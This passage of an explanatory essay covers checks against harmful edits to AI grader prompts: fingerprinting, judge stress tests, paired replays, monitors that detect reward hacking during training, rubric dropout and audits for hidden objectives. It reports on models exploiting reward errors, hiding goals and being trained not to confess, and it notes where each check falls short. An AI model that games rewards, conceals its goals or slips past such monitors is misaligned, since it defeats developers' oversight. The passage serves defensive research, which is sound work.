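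A reviewer's approval is a weaker check when an edit reads well. Human judges, like the language models, tended to prefer Ding and colleagues' altered prompts to the originals, but they were comparing the quality of the prompts. A reviewer who asks which answers would score higher or lower under the new wording has a better chance of noticing the harm.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a number that a standard formula computes from a text. Changing one comma gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same number. If the training software stores the grader prompt's fingerprint with every reward, a program can compare it with the fingerprints of approved prompts and halt the run if none match. A common type of fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so storing one for each of a million episodes would take 32 megabytes.

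Fingerprints can show that the text in use differs from the text people approved, as Grok's real prompts apparently differed from its published ones in July 2025. If a developer later discovers a bad prompt, the stored fingerprints also identify every episode scored under it. The software should compute the fingerprint from the request the judge receives, because a fingerprint of the file would still match if another program altered the text before it reached the judge.

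A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the approved text is harmless. A fingerprint check also covers only the prompt, so it would have missed the error at Anthropic, where the reward code received the policy's private reasoning along with the answers. How often an approval rule or a fingerprint check would stop a harmful edit in practice is unknown.

### More judges, more examples, more benchmarks

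Ding and colleagues tested three common ways to make a judge or its validation more robust. They gave the judge two or four worked examples with correct verdicts, had three judges vote, or required the altered prompt to keep its accuracy on a second benchmark as well. The second benchmark for helpfulness was SHP, a collection of human preferences, and for harmlessness it was the safety part of RewardBench. The table shows how far accuracy on the target data still fell, in percentage points.

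| Benchmark and target | No extra measure | Worked examples | Three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Arena real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| UltraFeedback, Arena creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| hh-rlhf, PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Worked examples hardly helped, even though the researchers report whichever number of examples did better. The second benchmark was the best measure in three rows but had no effect on the worst loss. The margin of error for tests of this size is about 4 points, so only the improvement from 9.5 to 4.3 is clearly more than chance.

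The second benchmark probably missed the loss on RMB because it had too few answers of the kind that the altered prompt misjudges. Adding benchmarks helps only if they resemble the material that the judge will grade, so the most direct remedy is to label some of that material. The largest fall, from 82.6% to 54.7% on RMB, would be more than four times its standard error with just 100 labelled pairs. An 80% chance of detecting a fall of 9.5 points would take about 420 pairs, or fewer if the developer tests both prompts on the same pairs.

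Voting did little because the judges shared a rubric. If each of three judges is wrong about a pair with probability $q$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

$$q^2(3 - 2q)$$

If three judges vote and each is independently wrong with probability $q$, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time when $q$ is 0.2, which is why voting works against scattered mistakes. But if the rubric favours shorter answers and the longer answer is better, a judge that follows the rubric will usually be wrong about that pair. When $q$ is 0.9, the majority is wrong 97.2% of the time, which is worse than a single judge, because two judges that follow the bad instruction outvote one that doesn't.

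Ding and colleagues didn't try giving each judge a separately written rubric. That would remove the shared rubric as a source of error, although judges trained on similar data could still share other mistakes.

### Stress tests and balanced orders

Some tests look for weaknesses in a judge without new human labels. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program from RAND that rewrites answers with known scores. One test changes a good answer so that it breaks the rubric, which should change the judge's verdict. Other tests alter only the layout, paraphrase the answer, or change its length but not its content, and the score should stay the same. The program also resends identical answers to measure ordinary noise.

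The researchers used it to test GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and two Claude models as judges on four benchmarks. None was reliable on all four. One benchmark, FORTRESS, asks about threats to national security and public safety. On average, the judges gave the right verdict on only 50% of its reversed answers.

The program changes the answers, not the grader prompt, so it was not designed to detect tampering. A developer could still run it before and after an edit to the prompt and compare the results. The length tests would be the most relevant to the altered prompts in Ding's study, because a judge that had begun to score short answers higher might mark down the longer version. But both versions have the same content, so a judge that had only stopped rewarding useful extra content could pass. Nobody appears to have tried the program on those prompts.

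Such a check would also need far more data than this study, which used about ten answers per test on three of the benchmarks. A judge that passes seven times out of ten could have a true pass rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrases do, but noise may explain much of the difference. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the average pass rates for three kinds of layout change were 35%, 40% and 52.5%, but the rate was only 37.5% even when the judges received identical essays again.

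Combining judges didn't help here either. On 32 edited records of AI agents at work, the best trio was right 90.6% of the time, the same as the two best single judges.

Balanced ordering addresses one weakness, judges' tendency to favour score levels in certain positions. The judge scores each answer several times with the levels in different orders, and the developer averages the results. Xu and colleagues found that ten random orders worked about as well as ten balanced ones. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating a single order ten times gave only 8%, so most of the benefit comes from varying the order.

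Telling the judge to ignore the order of the levels left the bias at 99% of its usual strength. Giving it reference answers for the two ends of the scale reduced the bias to 66%. Averaging scores across different orders of the levels improved agreement with people mainly for judges with a strong bias, and it takes at least three times as many judge calls. Averaging would cancel most of the effect of an edit that only reordered the levels. It would not correct for changed criteria, because the judge reads the same criteria in every order.

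### Replaying the old and new prompts on live answers

A developer can see what an edit does without knowing which verdicts are right. In a paired replay, the judge grades the same answers under the old prompt and the new one, and someone examines the verdicts that changed. The answers should come from the current policy, since those are the answers the new prompt will reward or discourage.

Suppose the judge compares 940 pairs of answers and changes its choice in 47 of them, or 5%. If the edit had nothing to do with length, about half of the changes would go to the longer answer. Suppose instead that the edit really sends 70% of changes to the shorter one. The number of changed verdicts needed to detect that lean is

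$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.7 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 47$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real lean. On average, 33 of the 47 changes would favour the shorter answer and 14 the longer, so shorter answers would win 19 more of the 940 comparisons, a shift of 2 percentage points.

A benchmark of 1,000 labelled pairs could easily miss a 2-point loss of accuracy. The replay can detect a shift of that size because it sets aside the 893 pairs whose verdict did not change, and it needs no human labels. Larger shifts are easier to detect. A 9.5-point fall in accuracy, like the one on real-world questions in Ding's study, means that at least 9.5% of verdicts changed, which would be about 89 of the 940 pairs.

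A weaker lean takes more data to detect. For a 60/40 lean, the formula gives 194 changed verdicts, or 3,880 pairs if 5% of verdicts change. If random variation between runs changes another 3% of verdicts, split evenly between longer and shorter answers, the 70/30 lean shrinks to about 62/38 and the developer needs about 1,550 pairs. The developer can measure this variation by sending the old prompt twice.

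Finding the feature that the changed verdicts favor is harder. The calculation assumes that the reviewer already suspects length. A reviewer who tests 20 features at once needs a stricter standard to avoid false alarms, which raises the requirement to about 90 changed verdicts, or 1,800 pairs. Alternatively, a person or a language model could read some of the changed verdicts, suggest what they have in common, and test the suggestion on fresh pairs.

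A narrow preference is hard to find by either method. If a company comes up in 0.5% of pairs, 940 pairs will include about five that mention it. Even if the edit changed all five verdicts in the company's favour, five random changes would all go in the same direction 6% of the time. A developer worried about favouritism would have to choose questions where it could show up.

An honest edit also moves verdicts in a consistent direction, often on purpose. For example, Weng's group moved verdicts this way by switching from a strict to a lenient safety policy. A replay therefore can't distinguish a harmful edit from a useful one. It shows what the edit does, and the reviewer has to compare that with the reason the edit's author gave.

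For rubric-based training, the developer should compare advantages as well as raw scores, since a shift shared by every answer in a group cancels out when advantages are calculated. Regrading whole groups with the edited prompt would show which answers training now encourages and which it discourages.

Before starting a much larger run, the developer can also train two small models, one on labels made with each version of the prompt, and compare their answers. Ding and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to measure the damage from their altered prompts. The judge that compares the two models would need a prompt that the edit had not changed.

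### While the policy trains

Once training begins, a developer can look for habits that become more common in the policy's answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this on the six CHERRL runs in which a policy learned to exploit a planted bonus. An AI agent read each run's logs, which contained the step number, question, answer, rubric and total score. The researchers removed the separate quality and bonus scores because a real developer would not have them.

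The agent first compares early and late answers and guesses what has changed. It then counts how often the suspected feature appears at steps in between, and examines the steps where the count starts to rise. With the better of two underlying models, it raised an alert in all six runs, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the run that rewarded a rigid three-part format, which spread slowly. In the other five runs the average error was under 8 steps.

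Simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and assessed each step separately, did much worse. They missed all three medical runs, even when the researchers also gave them the scores. A friendly closing phrase looks harmless in one medical answer and becomes suspicious only when a comparison over time shows it appearing in more and more answers.

Four general-purpose coding agents with access to the same logs also noticed exploitation in all six runs, but their timing was less accurate, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. The specialised design therefore improves timing more than detection. It costs about 5 cents a run in the researchers' comparison, while the coding agents cost up to $1.56.

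All six runs in the test contained exploitation, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The researchers left out the policies they had trained without a bonus and two others that never began to exploit one. The agent was less reliable at describing the exploitation than at dating its start. For the medical run that rewarded self-praise, one version of the agent put the start within a step of the reference but described the habit as a format template.

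A developer who knows exactly when exploitation began may still blame the wrong edit. The planted bonuses were present from the start of training, but exploitation began 68 to 478 steps later. A developer who checked only the edits made in the days just before an alert could miss the cause.

A tampered rubric could be harder for such an agent to catch than CHERRL's bonuses, which rewarded a feature missing from the rubric the agent could read. If an edited rubric openly rewarded brevity, shorter answers would look like successful training.

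An independent test set can help catch a harmful edit. Yang and colleagues tested the model every 20 training steps on HealthBench-Hard, 1,000 medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. The training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. This comparison could also reveal damage from an edited training rubric, because the physicians' criteria are separate from it. It would fail if the same person could edit both sets of criteria, or if the test didn't measure the quality that the edit harmed.

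Yang and colleagues used these checks to evaluate rubric dropout, a method meant to prevent reward hacking. At each training step, the software removes a random share of each rubric's criteria before computing the reward. All the answers to one question lose the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. A policy that has learned an easy way to satisfy one criterion therefore earns nothing for it at some steps.

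The benefits of dropping criteria were moderate. Late in training, dropping about half of them raised the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones. Dropping 30% to 50% worked best, and at 60% the medical policy did slightly worse than with none dropped. With half the criteria dropped, the policy's score on scientific questions still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when none were dropped. The researchers trained one policy per setting, but the direction of the effect was similar for three model sizes.

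Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement and ordinary dropout removes each with probability 0.5, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. Block dropout gave better results than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at every model size.

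Nobody has tested dropout on a tampered rubric, and there is little reason to expect it to protect against tampering. Suppose a harmful criterion carries a tenth of the weight. If half the criteria are dropped at each step, the harmful one counts at only half the steps, but its share of the remaining weight is then about twice as large, so its average effect is nearly unchanged. Yang and colleagues show that dropout makes the training signal noisier where it depends on a single criterion, which may slow learning without changing its direction. Dropout also cannot restore a deleted criterion or undo an edit to the general instructions.

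### Auditing the finished model

Examining the trained model is the last chance to notice a harmful edit before release. In 2025, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) tested whether auditors could find a hidden goal without being told what to look for. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models favour, even when users would not want it. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these errors and for not saying why. The model then exploited the other five as well.

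Three of the four teams that investigated had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the cause, after 1.5, 10 and 31 total hours of work. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours in more than 70 hours. The teams also differed in size and experience, and the fourth came from outside Anthropic, so the difference in access may not fully explain the results.

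The three successful teams solved the game by finding the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of one of the collections they received. An edit to a grader prompt would leave no such documents in the training data. The closest equivalents would be the prompt and the scores it produced, so auditors would need access to both. The game is good evidence that access to training material helps, but weaker evidence that auditors could trace a model's habit to a few altered sentences in a prompt.

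Later work shows that how well a check works depends heavily on how the model was trained. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. Two questioning techniques had drawn relevant information from Anthropic's model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but they almost never worked on the new one. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited the invented errors, but they are unsure whether it would have helped someone who did not already know the answer.

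In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (February 2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if one was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might succeed more often.

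The investigator reliably found flattery and self-promotion just by talking to the models, because these habits appear in ordinary answers. That is encouraging for catching the broad shifts that a grader edit is most likely to cause. However, models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than those that had learned it from descriptions. When they had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. A policy trained with an edited grader also learns from examples, not descriptions, so it may be similarly hard to audit, though it would have had no training in concealment unless the edit rewarded that too.

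Weaker copies of a suspect model may be easier to question than the model itself. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained ordinary Llama models to imitate 14 of the AuditBench models on everyday chat questions. When asked directly to reveal any hidden behaviour, the originals did so in 22% of answers on average and the copies in 65%. The copies' figure is somewhat inflated because it is the highest from many points in training, but the researchers report that the result doesn't depend on this choice. In a separate test, an AI auditor given only three answers identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the originals. Copies of a model without a hidden behaviour rarely reported having one.

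The gains were much smaller when the copy was a different model with 8 billion parameters, or when the original had received the stronger training against confessing. Prasanna and colleagues also limited the study to models that had learned about their behaviour from documents, because those models can describe it. Models that learn from example conversations rarely can, even before anyone trains them to keep it secret. A policy that has learned brevity or needless refusal from a grader may likewise be unable to describe it, and a developer would learn more by measuring answer length and counting refusals.
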